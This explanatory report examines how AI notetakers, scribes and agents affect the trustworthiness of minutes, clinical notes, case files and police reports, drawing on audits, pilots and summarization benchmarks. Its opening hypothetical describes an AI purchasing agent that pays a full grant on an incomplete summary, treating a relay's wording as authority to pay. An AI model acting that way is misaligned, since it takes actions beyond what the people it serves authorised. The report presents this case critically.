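# Keeping records trustworthy when an AI relays or summarizes others' decisions

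## What makes a record trustworthy and where AI now comes in

A record of a decision lets people who were not present when it was made act on it, and lets others check later whether they acted correctly. The Digital Preservation Coalition's *What is a record?* quotes ISO 15489, the international standard for records management, which defines a record as information that an organization or person creates, receives and maintains "as evidence and as an asset". Clerks, secretaries and caseworkers used to write nearly all such records. AI language models now draft many of them, and other AI systems read and act on the drafts.

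Suppose a seven-member funding committee votes four to three to approve a grant, on the condition that a survey is done first. One of the three dissenters asks for her objection to be recorded. An AI notetaker on the call summarizes the item as "The committee approved the grant." A purchasing agent, an AI model that can make payments through the organization's accounting software, acts on that line and pays the full amount the same afternoon, although no survey has been done.

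No one in this story lied or tampered with a file. Five separate questions help to find what went wrong.

- Is the record faithful? It is if its source record (the recording, roll call or other material behind it) supports everything in it. The committee did vote and the motion did pass, so word by word the summary has support. A stricter reader would object that the source supports only a conditional approval.
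- Is it complete? It is if nothing that it was supposed to contain is missing. The condition, the 4–3 count and the objection are all absent, though whether each of them had to be there depends on the rules for that kind of record.
- Is it unaltered? Records managers call this property integrity. The summary has it: the sentence is exactly the one the notetaker produced.
- Who wrote it? The documented history of a record (who or what produced it, from which sources, and when) is its provenance. The purchasing agent received a line of text with nothing to show that a model had written it and that no clerk had read it.
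- Did the person named have authority to decide? The committee did. The notetaker did not; it was a relay, a system passing on a decision that it had no power to make. The agent treated the relay's wording as if it were the committee's own instruction to pay.

The Digital Preservation Coalition uses a slightly different set of marks for a trustworthy record, namely authenticity, reliability, integrity and usability. It defines a reliable record as one whose contents are both full and accurate. Separating those two qualities is useful because they are checked differently. A reader can check a summary's accuracy by looking up each statement in the source. To check that the summary is full, the reader has to search the source for what it omits, and needs a rule about what belongs in it. Authority is not one of the coalition's four marks, and an authentic, accurate and unaltered record can document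 a decision by someone who had no right to make it.

### Transcripts, minutes and official records

A transcript records what people said word for word, while minutes are a shorter account, mainly of what the body did. Allen (2019), in *“Full and Accurate” Minutes*, a guide for local boards in North Carolina, traces the distinction to a 1996 case, *Maready v. City of Winston-Salem*. The plaintiff complained that a county's minutes of two closed sessions noted only that "discussion" had taken place. The state's supreme court found the minutes sufficient because the board had taken no action in those sessions, and minutes should mainly record "what was done at the meeting, not what was said by the members". The *Maready* minimum still applies to ordinary meetings, but the legislature later required a fuller account of closed sessions, and hearings in which a board acts like a court need a detailed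 record of the evidence.

So the problem with the one-line summary is that it omits something even short minutes should include, not that it is short. Allen advises clerks to record the exact wording of each motion as the chair put it to the vote, since that is what the members acted on. The survey condition was part of the motion, so minutes without it describe a motion the committee never passed.

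Whether minutes should include the vote count is less clear. Robert's Rules of Order, the standard American manual of meeting procedure, calls for totals only in certain situations, such as a ballot. Allen recommends them more widely because some motions need more than a simple majority, and if the minutes record only "passed", someone could later claim that the motion failed. If the grant had needed two thirds of the seven members, or five votes, the committee's four would not have been enough. "Approved" would then be false, but a reader couldn't tell that from the sentence. A dissenter on a North Carolina city council or county board, like any other member, can insist that the minutes show how each member voted on a motion. The board may include or leave out her reasons, because they are part of what members said.

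The official record is the account others are entitled to act on, and it is often less detailed than the other texts available. In the US House of Representatives, the *Congressional Record* carries the debate, and the *Journal* lists the chamber's actions without it, as the Congressional Research Service's *The House Journal* explains. The *Journal* is the official record, according to GovInfo's *Journal of the House of Representatives*. It contains every motion and vote. One clerk takes notes on the floor, another writes them up, the parliamentarians review the manuscript and the Speaker approves it. Records managers apply the same reasoning to office software. RIMPA's *Guideline for MS Team Meeting Recordings* (2026) advises against letting Microsoft Teams recordings and transcripts replace formal minutes. An AI summary may still be a public record in the legal sense, open to anyone who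 asks for it, without being the official record of what a body decided.

Minutes become official when the body that met votes to approve them. The UNC School of Government's *What is the process for the review and approval of minutes* describes three stages for local boards. The clerk prepares a draft. Members read it and note the changes they want. Then the board, in a properly called meeting, votes on those changes and on the final text. A member cannot order the clerk to alter the draft without a board vote. Until the board approves them, the minutes "are not official", as Allen writes in *What are “Full and Accurate” Minutes?* (2019), and many clerks mark them "Draft" to prevent confusion. Signatures are customary in North Carolina but optional.

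Approval makes the minutes the official record, but it is weaker evidence that they are accurate. Allen notes that new members may vote on the minutes of meetings held before they joined, and should approve them unless they have specific evidence of a mistake. A board can correct approved minutes later, but only to make them "speak the truth", in the words of a 1924 judgment. If the commissioners in that case really had voted for an unlawful tax, they had no power to amend the minutes to say otherwise. The approval vote also does not reopen the decision. Under Hartlepool Borough Council's *Constitution Part 4*, the rulebook of an English council, members may discuss only the accuracy of the minutes when approving them, so the three who opposed the grant could ask for the missing condition to be added but could not argue the grant again.

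Members usually vote on minutes at the next meeting, which may be weeks away. The purchasing agent paid within hours, based on a draft that nobody was yet entitled to rely on. Minutes also had to wait for approval when clerks drafted them, but a clerk's draft went to members and did not trigger a payment.

Clifford Chance's *Generative AI tools in the boardroom* (2026), a law firm's advice to company boards, also recommends that the board approve its minutes at the next meeting. It then recommends deleting the AI-generated material used to prepare them, unless litigation, an investigation or some other duty requires the company to keep it. Deletion limits what the company has to store and disclose, but if no other recording survives, nobody can later compare the approved minutes with what people said.

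### How a notetaker works, and where it goes wrong

AI models now come between the people who decide and the record when they summarize meetings, report how votes went, or, as agents, pass on approvals and the results of software tools.

The UK government's Incubator for AI built a notetaker called Minute and piloted it with 22 English councils. A successor for housing officers is in development, according to *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026), a post from MHCLG, the ministry responsible for local government. The ministry hopes to reach about 1,000 users in at least 12 councils by the end of the financial year. The new tool's design requires an officer to review every draft before any of it reaches a case record.

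Minute works in stages, and each stage can introduce its own kind of error. NDX:Try's *Minute*, a page on a government site where councils can test software, describes the stages, as does Rumens's *It only takes a minute* (2025), an account of West Berkshire Council's trial of the tool for planning committees.

Speech recognition first turns the sound into text, and it can get a word wrong or leave one out. Next, the software tells the voices apart and labels them. In the NDX:Try version, a person must then enter the names by hand, and one wrong entry would assign everything a speaker said to somebody else. The State Records Office of Western Australia's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Record Keeping* (2026) identifies meetings with several speakers or overlapping dialogue as a source of mistakes. In the grant case, the objection could be recorded under the name of a member who voted yes.

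For planning committees, Minute also predicts where each agenda item begins. If it misplaces a boundary, the survey condition could end up under the next item. *AI-generated content and accuracy*, a notice from Open Council Network, which publishes AI summaries of council meetings, says that its systems can merge topics incorrectly. It also says that a meeting may discuss an earlier decision without making a new one, a distinction that a summary can easily lose.

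A language model then writes the minutes from the transcript, following a template with headings such as key decisions and action items. This is the most likely place for the condition to have been lost, because the software selects what to include. A clerk who knows the committee knows that its conditions matter, but the State Records Office of Western Australia points out that an AI notetaker has no such knowledge of the organization and cannot judge which points need elaboration. Minute adds citations that let an officer trace a statement back to the transcript. These are useful for checking that the summary is faithful but much less useful for checking that it is complete, because a missing condition has no citation to follow.

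Finally, an officer corrects the draft, by hand or with more help from the AI, and downloads it for publication. Rumens states explicitly that the officer, not the tool, creates the final record. But if the AI makes the last edits, those need checking too.

Vote counts depend heavily on the first two stages because a roll call consists of names and one-word answers. Red Tape Recordings' *City Council Meeting* (2026), a transcript of a council meeting in Fraser, Michigan, shows how answers can be lost. The clerk calls seven names to take attendance, and the transcript has no answer after the first three. Three people then answer, the seventh member is absent, and a voice confirms that there is still a quorum. A program counting from this text alone would find three of seven members present, one short of a majority. The transcript has other errors, such as "Mayor Proto-Modell" for what must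 be a mayor pro tem, and the site warns readers that no person has reviewed the text. A recorded vote takes the same form as this attendance call, and in a 4–3 decision one lost "yes" would produce a tie.

### How an agent works, and where it goes wrong

An agent has more parts than a notetaker. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes a model working with a harness. The harness is the software that runs the model and operates tools for it. It gives the model a task, source material and a list of tools. The model writes a request, such as to pay a sum to an account. The harness runs the payment tool, returns the output to the model and usually logs both the request and the output. This cycle repeats until the model writes a closing message for the user.

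The material an agent works from may already be wrong. The model may request the wrong payment, the tool may fail but return something that looks like success, or the harness may leave an event out of the log. The agent's closing message may also be wrong. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that ends with "Your flight has been booked", when success depends on whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Mistakes can compound over a long task, and they may appear in one run but not another because the same agent behaves differently from run to run. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate on a task will succeed in three runs in a row only about 42% of the time, so one successful trial is weak evidence that it will report correctly next week.

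In the grant case, the purchasing agent made none of these errors after its first step. It requested a payment, the payment went through, and its closing message matched its log. A reviewer who saw only that log would find nothing wrong. The sentence the agent started from was faulty, and the agent was wrong to treat it as permission.

Proposals to make such records safer use three technical terms. A log is a running list of entries that software writes as events happen. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, which changes if the data change. A digital signature is a code showing that the holder of a particular secret key endorsed exactly these data. Hashes and signatures help establish whether a record was altered and who wrote it. But if the record reads "The committee approved the grant" and leaves out the condition on that approval, they would preserve the sentence without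 supplying the missing condition.

### The comparison with human clerks

People get records wrong as well, and approval does not always catch it. The St. Johns Tattler's *The Nov. 17 minutes are approved, and the conflicting roll survived* (2026) reports that a county board approved minutes showing a motion as carried 5/0 directly above a roll of three votes to two. An AI-drafted record should therefore be compared with what people produce in the same job under the same pressure, and in some jobs that standard is modest. MHCLG describes frontline council staff writing up case notes when they find time between appointments. NDX:Try says minutes take two to four hours per meeting to produce manually and less than 15 minutes with Minute, but the second figure covers only generating the draft, not an officer's time to check it.

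The city commission of Birmingham, Michigan, discussed using AI for its meeting minutes in December 2025 (Lovins, 2025, *City drops talks of AI use for meeting minutes*). One commissioner, Brad Host, called the existing minutes subjective and thought AI would make them more comprehensive. The city manager replied that an employee would still have to read and correct the AI's output, and another commissioner and the city attorney pointed out that minutes are not supposed to be transcripts. Nobody seconded Host's motion to put the matter on a formal agenda. His complaint had some merit, since a clerk decides what to leave out. But a model does too, and longer minutes would not show that it had chosen well. In Lovins's account, nobody at the meeting compared a clerk's minutes with a model's for the same session.

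## Reports from councils, clinics, social work and policing

Most evidence about AI-drafted records in everyday use comes from audits, interviews, pilots and news reports. These sources show what kinds of mistakes get into drafts, and occasionally how far those mistakes spread.

### Medical notes in Ontario

An AI scribe records the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note. Supply Ontario, the Canadian province's purchasing agency, approved 20 of these products for health professionals to buy. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government*, an audit published in May 2026 by the Office of the Auditor General of Ontario, covers how the agency chose them.

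The auditors reviewed a trial that Supply Ontario had run during the bidding and did not test the products themselves. The agency sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The bidders ran their software and returned the notes, and medical professionals judged whether each note was accurate and complete. All 20 products that won approval had made mistakes.

- Nine invented something, such as a referral for therapy, an order for blood tests or a statement that the doctor had found no masses.
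- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed.
- Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes.
- Six of those seventeen did so in both notes.

Omission was therefore the most common fault, found at least once in 85% of products. A reader could easily miss this because the audit's chart of error types shows only the six products that failed twice. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, repeats that lower figure, reporting that 30% of products had omissions.

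All these figures count products, not notes. Each of the 20 products produced one note for each of the two recordings, for a total of 40 notes. Twelve products named the wrong drug in one or both of their notes, so between 12 and 24 of the 40 notes (30% to 60%) contained this error. This range is based on only two staged conversations.

The trial may have made the software look better than it is. Vendors produced the notes without the evaluators watching. They signed a statement that they had not edited the notes, but they could have run each recording several times and submitted the best result. However, the trial took place before the purchasing arrangement began in April 2025, and the products have probably changed since. As the auditors describe it, no doctors wrote notes from the same recordings, so the trial can't show how the software's notes compare with doctors' notes.

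Accuracy counted for little when Supply Ontario chose AI scribe products. It was worth 20 of 530 points, about 4%, while a business presence in Ontario was worth 159 points, or 30%. The approved products averaged 12 out of 20 for accuracy. A bidder needed 371 points in total but had no minimum to meet on any one criterion, so a product could have scored zero for accuracy and still passed. Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to increase accuracy's weight, saying that its mandatory and technical criteria together already gave accuracy enough weight. *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* (Healthy Debate, 2026), written by doctors who use scribes themselves, says the bigger finding was that the agency relied on vendors' reports about their own products without verifying them.

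The responsible minister, Stephen Crawford, replied that the errors happened while the province was reviewing the products and not "in operational use with doctors", according to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*. That is correct, but the province later approved the products that made the errors. Crawford also said that practitioners will always review the notes before making a decision, according to 105.9 The Region's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool* (2026). Doctors did receive guidelines telling them to review the notes, but the auditors found that the software did not require them to confirm that they had. Supply Ontario has promised only to find out whether requiring this is feasible.

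More than 5,000 physicians take part in the program and nobody has reported harm to a patient, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. The lack of reports is only mildly reassuring, because a doctor who overlooks a wrong drug in a note won't report it.

The audit also describes notes that, like the grant committee's summary, went out before anyone had reviewed or approved them. In September 2024 an unapproved transcription tool, which a former staff member of an Ontario hospital had used, recorded patient information at a meeting and automatically sent its notes to current and former staff.

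### Social workers' case records

In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI's effects on society, published a study of AI transcription in social work. Its researchers held 39 interviews across 17 local authorities, mostly with social workers who used the tools.

Professional Social Work Magazine's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* reports that the software had "indicated that there was suicidal ideation" in a client who had never raised the subject. A social worker caught the false statement before it reached the case file, but other mistakes got through. An interviewee described wrong names in a child's file and a passage about somebody's cat.

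Some drafts had the wrong emphasis. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, gave the example of a draft that dwelt on things like the weather or someone's pets when the social worker needed it to cover the parents' intense arguments, which were distressing the child. Every statement in such a draft could be faithful to the conversation, and the social worker would still have to know the case to see what was wrong.

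Some interviewees checked a draft by skimming it for two minutes before pasting it into the council's system, while others went through it line by line and saved no time. Nobody said that errors remained in their own records, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in their colleagues' records. The institute may have happened to interview the careful ones, but it seems at least as likely that people overrate their own checking.

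Some faults would escape even a careful check. In *Scribe and prejudice*, Parker (2026) gives the example of a slight but persistent gender bias in summaries, which she thinks a social worker would find harder to spot than a plain mistake. Each note might look acceptable, and the pattern would show only across many of them.

The interviews show that these errors happen but not how often. Bruff says the frequency is hard to determine because each council evaluates its own tool and mostly measures time saved. One manager wanted to know whether AI would let social workers make two home visits a day instead of one. If councils use the saved hours for extra visits, social workers will have less time for checking, and Parker argues that councils should protect that time.

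Social workers described large benefits, though these too are self-reported. Some halved the time they spent on documents, while others saved only a few minutes here and there. People told the researchers that they could leave work on time for the first time in years, and that they listened better when they did not have to take notes. Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland reports savings of up to nine hours a week on average from its pilot of a commercial tool, Magic Notes. The figure comes from Stephen Morgan, the director who introduced the tool. He also considers the new records more detailed and accurate. He plans to repeat a study of how staff spend their time, which will test the time savings but not the quality of the records.

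An AI draft can also contain things a person would have missed. Joung, Nam and colleagues designed an AI scribe and gave it to four social workers in South Korea for two weeks (*Making Visible, Making Invisible*). The participants said it brought up information they had missed during client interviews. The evidence is thin, since only four people took part and the researchers were studying their own tool, but it counts against assuming that the human note is the complete one.

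Public acceptance seems to depend on whether someone checks the AI's summary. At the same webinar, Jed Meers of the University of York described an experiment in which English carers read one of three versions of a care assessment. In the first, the social worker took notes by hand. In the second, an AI tool took the notes and a social worker checked the summary. In the third, the AI tool took the notes and no check was mentioned. Carers rated the third version lower on nearly every measure. They rated the checked AI version higher than handwritten notes on transparency but lower on privacy. These ratings reflect opinions about fairness and don't measure accuracy.

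Practice varies. Some councils ban the tools for statutory work, and some police forces do not allow them in joint meetings with social workers and children. The institute asked for common guidance, and in November the Department for Education published *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which is not binding and applies only to England.

### Council minutes

The pilot of Minute produced many opinions but few measurements. The Incubator for AI chose 25 councils from 52 applicants in 2025, and 22 of them used the tool. More than 400 people tested it, according to the Local Government Association's *Community led innovation in local government*. Some said it halved their note-taking time. One council estimated that it cut the time spent recapping meetings by up to 90%, depending on the meeting. Councils rated their likelihood of recommending Minute at an average of 8.5 out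 of 10.

These estimates come from councils that volunteered, and the team that built the tool collected the user feedback. Many participants also thought the quality of their work had improved. However, the association's key findings concern collaboration, governance and staff skills, and none gives the share of drafts that contained errors.

Councils also used Minute in ways its designers had not intended. Some used the template for planning meetings to minute other long or complex meetings. This saved them from waiting for a new template, but the headings influence what the model includes, so a borrowed template could have no place for something that the rules of the body being minuted require.

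For Local Transcribe, Minute's successor for housing officers, MHCLG plans to move from periodic manual reviews to continuous automated checks of transcription accuracy, summary quality and bias. It will also measure how long case notes take before officers get the tool, so that claims about time saved do not depend on memory. In July 2026 it was still preparing a trial with five councils. An automated check that compares a summary with its transcript cannot detect a word that the speech recognition missed.

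In the United States, the best-known claims come from clerks and vendors. Heather Minor, the clerk of Long View, North Carolina, a town of about 5,300 people, told Smart Cities Dive that she used to spend four to eight hours on the minutes of each meeting and now spends 30 to 60 minutes using a product called ClerkMinutes. This estimate from one satisfied customer implies a saving of at least three hours per meeting, more than the two hours or so that the company's founder gives as typical. The founder also says more than 450 municipalities use the product.

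Minor also thinks the new minutes are more accurate. She says she sometimes transposed numbers when she typed minutes herself, and that the software got every figure right after a recent budget meeting. This is plausible, because a person replaying a recording in 15-second pieces for hours will make slips. But copying figures is a different skill from deciding that a condition belongs in the minutes, and she gives no example of the software doing the second.

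In Western Australia, the City of Perth council rejected a staff request to use Microsoft Copilot to help record three committees, by 5 votes to 4 on 29 April 2026, according to *City of Perth Knocks Back Staff Plea to Use AI* (Palmer, 2026). Staff already used Copilot for budget workshops and wanted to extend it because they were short of people. Lord Mayor Bruce Reynolds said that traditional minutes had caused no problem for many years, and councillor Viktor Ko asked who would be responsible if AI minutes were wrong. Supporters called the change common sense and a help to staff.

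In Perth, the deputy lord mayor, David Goncalves, accepted that AI could make the work more efficient but wanted councillors to have confidential access to the recordings or transcripts so that they could verify the minutes. Staff replied that these were working materials, which state law did not automatically entitle councillors to see. The council rejected his proposal 2–7. If the council had adopted Copilot on the staff's terms, councillors would have approved minutes they had no automatic right to check against the recording.

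Downtown Publications reports that the city manager of Birmingham, Michigan, objected to AI-generated minutes partly because, she said, they do not meet the standards of Robert's Rules or the Open Meetings Act.

### Police reports

Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, drafts police reports from body-camera audio. The officer then edits and approves the text. Outside observers have learned more about how hard these reports are to identify than about how accurate they are. The digital-rights group EFF found that people outside a police department have trouble finding out whether its officers use AI for reports, and even more trouble obtaining only the reports that AI helped write. According to an opinion article in Policing Insight, police chiefs had the same difficulty because officers pasted the AI's text into their reports.

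Axon's Draft One does not keep the first draft of a police report. Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* quotes Axon's defence that the product mirrors existing practice, in which police save only the final, approved report.

When software writes the first draft of a police report, deleting that draft removes the best evidence of which sentences the officer wrote and which the officer merely accepted. Discarding drafts matters less when an officer writes the report alone, because every sentence is the officer's own. If an AI-drafted report later conflicts with the video, a court may be unable to tell whether the officer misremembered or the software transcribed the audio incorrectly. Since January 2026, California has required police departments to keep the original AI draft, according to Police1.

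In England, an AI error reached a West Midlands Police report that supported the authorities' decision to bar Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from their team's football match against Aston Villa in November 2025. The report, which assessed the risks of the match, cited an earlier match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place.

The home secretary asked the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, to examine the intelligence behind the assessment. HMICFRS gave its interim findings in a letter of 14 January 2026, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups*. According to extracts in Commsrisk, an interviewee told the inspectors that the false match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot and called it "an AI hallucination". The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had repeatedly denied to Parliament that the force used AI. He then admitted in a letter to MPs that it had,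 according to Computing's *West Midlands police admit AI error*.

Copilot served here as a search tool rather than a notetaker. The invented match does not explain the ban by itself, because the inspectors also criticized other parts of the intelligence work. Still, nothing in the final report showed that the claim came from an AI model, and its source was discovered only through an inspection ordered by the government.

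### Why case reports give no error rate

To calculate an error rate, someone has to count both the mistakes and the records checked. Case reports usually include only the mistakes that someone noticed and chose to mention. Suppose one council produces 1,000 AI drafts, 10 of which contain an error, and its staff check them all. A second council also produces 1,000 drafts, 100 of which contain an error, but its staff check only one draft in ten. Both councils will report about 10 errors, although the second council's error rate is ten times higher.

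Heavy use of AI summaries does not show how accurate they are unless someone publishes the results. The UK's Disclosure and Barring Service, which decides who may not work with children or vulnerable adults, now attaches an AI summary to every referral it receives, about 1,200 a month. Illingworth (2026), in *An AI Now Reads the Referrals That Decide Who Works With Children*, took these details from a government transparency record and found no published figure for how often the summaries are right.

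None of the cases above included a fair comparison with human note-takers, in which people and software would write up the same meeting and graders would check both versions against the recording without knowing which was which. Minor judged the software against her memory of her own slips, and Reynolds defended Perth's traditional minutes without citing any check of them. Parker accepts that the tools, if used responsibly, may produce notes as good as a stretched social worker's own, or better, but says that councils lack detailed information even on how the tools compare with one another.

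## Tests of whether AI summaries are accurate

Researchers can calculate an error rate, which case reports don't provide, by having a model summarize conversations for which they have full transcripts and checking every statement in the summaries. Other AI models now do most of this checking because there are too many statements for people to read, so each score also depends on how good the checker is.

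### How researchers score a summary

A faithfulness score takes four steps.

1. Split the summary into single claims. "The committee approved the grant and asked for a survey" contains two.
2. Find the part of the transcript that bears on each claim.
3. Label the claim supported if the transcript states it or directly implies it. Label it unsupported if the transcript contradicts it or has nothing to back it.
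4. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims in the summary.

To measure completeness, someone first lists the key facts that a good summary of the conversation should contain. A checker then looks for each fact in the summary. The score is the fraction of the listed facts that the summary includes.

Suppose the list for the grant decision has four key facts: the committee approved the grant, the approval depends on a survey being done first, the vote was 4–3, and one member put her objection on record. The table shows scores for the notetaker's summary and two alternatives.

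| Summary | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| "The committee approved the grant." | 1 of 1 (100%) | 1 of 4 (25%) |
| "The committee approved the grant 4–3, and one member put her objection on record." | 3 of 3 (100%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| "The committee approved the grant on condition that a survey comes first." | 2 of 2 (100%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |

All three summaries are fully faithful, including the two that drop the condition. The 4–3 version has the best completeness score, but a purchasing agent acting on it would still have paid too early. Both formulas give every fact the same weight, so anyone checking whether summaries keep conditions has to count conditions separately.

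A strict checker who did not accept an unconditional "approved" would give the notetaker's sentence a faithfulness score of zero instead of 100%.

A summary's completeness score depends on who lists the key facts it should contain. In the largest of the recent studies, *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026), an AI model, Gemini 3 Pro, extracted the key facts and then reviewed its own list. Four of the researchers decided on the facts it marked as doubtful, which left about 20 key facts per meeting. In one published example, a meeting about the design of a television remote control, the 19 key facts include the target price of 25 euros. They also include the animals that four participants drew, even details a clerk would leave out, such as an elephant that stood for a strong market player.

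In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) took the key facts from human-written minutes, so their list leaves out anything the minute-taker chose to omit. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) sorted key facts from meetings into decisions, proposals, opinions, reports and factual information. This comes closest to what a clerk needs, because it separates what a body decided from what somebody suggested. None of these lists follows a rule about what official minutes must contain, so a high completeness score does not mean a summary is adequate as minutes.

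### Scores for meetings

Zhou and colleagues collected 1,800 conversations from 13 existing datasets, 300 for each of six settings: everyday chat, media interviews, screenplays, customer service, healthcare and meetings. The meetings include US city councils, parliamentary committees, academic and product-design groups, and companies' earnings calls. The meetings average eight speakers and about 645 sentences. The researchers gave 28 models the same short instruction to summarize each conversation, with no template and no mention of votes or conditions. Another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, split the 50,400 summaries into claims and checked each claim.

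The table gives some of the results for meetings. Reasoning here means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

| Writer of the summary | Reasoning | Completeness | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | yes | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | yes | 67.9% | 97.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 61.6% | 97.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | yes | 55.0% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | no | 41.9% | 96.7% |
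| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 53.9% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | no | 34.2% | 97.9% |
| GPT-4o | no | 36.5% | 97.6% |
| GLM-4-9B-Chat | no | 19.2% | 96.9% |
| People (the datasets' own summaries) | | 15.1% | 80.8% |

Across all 28 models, faithfulness for meetings ranges only from 92.6% to 98.2%, while completeness ranges from 19.2% to 80.7%. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are almost equally faithful, but GPT-5 included more than twice as many key facts. Of the 20 or so key facts in an average meeting, GPT-5 left out about four and GPT-4o about 12. Omission was also the most common fault in Ontario's trial of medical scribes. An overall completeness score doesn't show whether the missing facts are mostly trivia or mostly conditions and dissents.

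Reasoning made summaries much more complete. None of the 14 models that ran without it included as many as half of the key facts from meetings. Five pairs of closely related models allow a more direct comparison, and in each pair the reasoning version included roughly 8 to 20 percentage points more of the key facts.

In all five pairs, the reasoning version scored slightly lower for faithfulness on meetings, by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Zhou and colleagues found the same tendency across the other settings and conclude that reasoning increases the risk of invented content. The checker's own mistakes could partly explain gaps this small, but the gaps are all in the same direction. Longer reasoning did not reliably improve faithfulness either.

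Zhou and colleagues recommend large models without reasoning for tasks where invented claims are the main danger, but that advice seems doubtful for meeting minutes. In summaries of 20 claims each, turning on reasoning in Qwen3-235B added about one unsupported claim for every 12 summaries, but it also added two or three key facts to every summary. An invented decision can do more harm than a missing one, but it is easier for a clerk to catch.

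The human-written summaries scored badly on both measures, but this does not show that models write better minutes than clerks. Those summaries average only about three to six sentences, and their writers never saw the list of 20 key facts. Their low faithfulness is harder to explain, but some writers may have used an agenda or other papers, in which case a true statement would count as unsupported because nobody said it aloud. Zhou and colleagues conclude only that the human summaries in these datasets are too sparse to serve as the standard for judging models.

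All 28 models in the study date from 2024 or 2025, and their makers have since replaced the main ones. GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-5, and Gemini 4, Qwen4-Max and Kimi K3.1 Pro replaced the Gemini 2.5, Qwen3 and Kimi K2 models. Completeness was rising quickly, since the GPT-4o version in the table came out only nine months before GPT-5. Current models therefore probably omit less than these figures suggest, though faithfulness had much less room to improve.

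### From single claims to a whole summary

GPT-5's average faithfulness across all six settings was 96.4%. This is the share of individual claims that were faithful, and the summaries in the study averaged about 22 claims, so a summary could easily still contain an error.

If a summary makes 20 claims, each with an independent 96.4% chance of being supported, the chance that all 20 are supported is 0.964^20, or about 48%. Slightly more than half of such summaries would therefore contain at least one unsupported claim. With GPT-5's higher score for meetings, 98.2%, about 70% of summaries would have no unsupported claims.

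Errors are probably not independent, because a model that misunderstands a motion may get several claims about it wrong. That would concentrate the errors in fewer summaries. At 96.4% accuracy per claim, a summary of 20 claims contains 0.72 errors on average. The share of flawless summaries could be anywhere from 28%, if every flawed summary had exactly one error, to 96.4%, if every flawed summary were wrong on all 20 claims. The published average alone is not enough to determine where in this range the true share falls.

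This calculation works only if the score counts claims, and some published scores count sentences. Min and colleagues asked people to mark each sentence of a summary for factual errors, and GPT-4o scored 86.1% on English texts. In Zhou and colleagues' study, its average was 96.3%. The two results need not conflict, because a sentence with four claims, each 96.3% likely to be right, has an 86% chance of containing no error. The match is partly luck, since the studies used different texts and checkers, but it shows how much a score can depend on whether it counts claims or sentences. Someone who put 86.1% into the 20-claim calculation would conclude that only 5% of summaries were flawless.

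### How lenient AI judges are

Sood and colleagues trained small models on five collections of meetings and used another model, called an AI judge, to grade the minutes those models wrote. Two annotators then checked the judge's decisions by independently re-labelling 741 of them, drawn from 30 meetings.

The annotators' instructions cover mistakes that matter in minutes. Under the rule "Proposals are not decisions", a claim that a body decided something is unsupported if the transcript contains only a proposal. A claim must also name the right speaker. A summary may make a figure less precise but not more precise, so it fails if it changes "around 25 euros" to "exactly 25 euros". On completeness, a summary that mentions an agreed budget increase but omits the figure does not capture the key fact that the increase was 12%. By the same rule, "The committee approved the grant" would not capture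 the survey condition.

When the judge made errors, it was usually too lenient. On faithfulness, the two annotators agreed with each other and disagreed with the judge 34 times. The judge had accepted an unsupported claim in 32 of those cases and rejected a supported one in two. On completeness, it was too lenient 18 times and too strict twice. The third quality graded was how much of a summary was worth recording. Across all three, the judge was too lenient in 87% to 94% of these errors. Sood and colleagues therefore treat their published scores as upper bounds.

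The inflation in the score depends on the share of unsupported claims that the judge passes. Suppose, for illustration, that it passes every supported claim and 60% of unsupported ones. If 97% of all claims pass, the 3% that fail are 40% of the unsupported claims, so 7.5% of all claims are unsupported. If errors are independent, a reader who assumed that 97% of claims were supported would expect 54% of 20-claim summaries to have no unsupported claims, when the correct figure is 21%.

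Scores from more accurate judges need less correction. Zhou and colleagues tested their judge against the majority labels of human annotators and report a balanced accuracy of 87.1%, which is the average of the share of supported claims it passes and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The judge passed about 98% of GPT-5's claims about meetings, so it must pass nearly all the supported ones. If it passed all of them, it would reject about 74% of the unsupported claims and pass the other 26%. In that case, 2.4% of GPT-5's claims about meetings would be unsupported, rather than the 1.8% that the judge rejected.

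Sood and colleagues argue that comparisons between systems are still valid despite the judge's leniency, because the same judge graded them all. That holds if the judge is equally lenient with every system, but it would fail if the judge missed more of one model's mistakes because they were subtler.

Newer models are not always better at checking summaries. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, compared checkers on 12 datasets, including one of city council meeting summaries. They scored each checker out of 100 on how well it identified both supported and unsupported claims. On the council meetings, GPT-4.1 scored 86.3, the later GPT-5.2 scored 79.8, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning scored 91.4. Their own small model, FaithLens, scored 87.2 and also explains each verdict. Running it on about 1,200 claims cost 10 cents, compared with $15.30 for GPT-5.2. At that price, a council could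 afford to check every claim in every draft, although these checks would not reveal what a draft left out.

A model that judges summaries should also not grade its own. Min and colleagues found a systematic bias when models evaluated summaries they had written. Zhou and colleagues used judges that were separate from the models under test, and Sood and colleagues chose a judge from a different model family.

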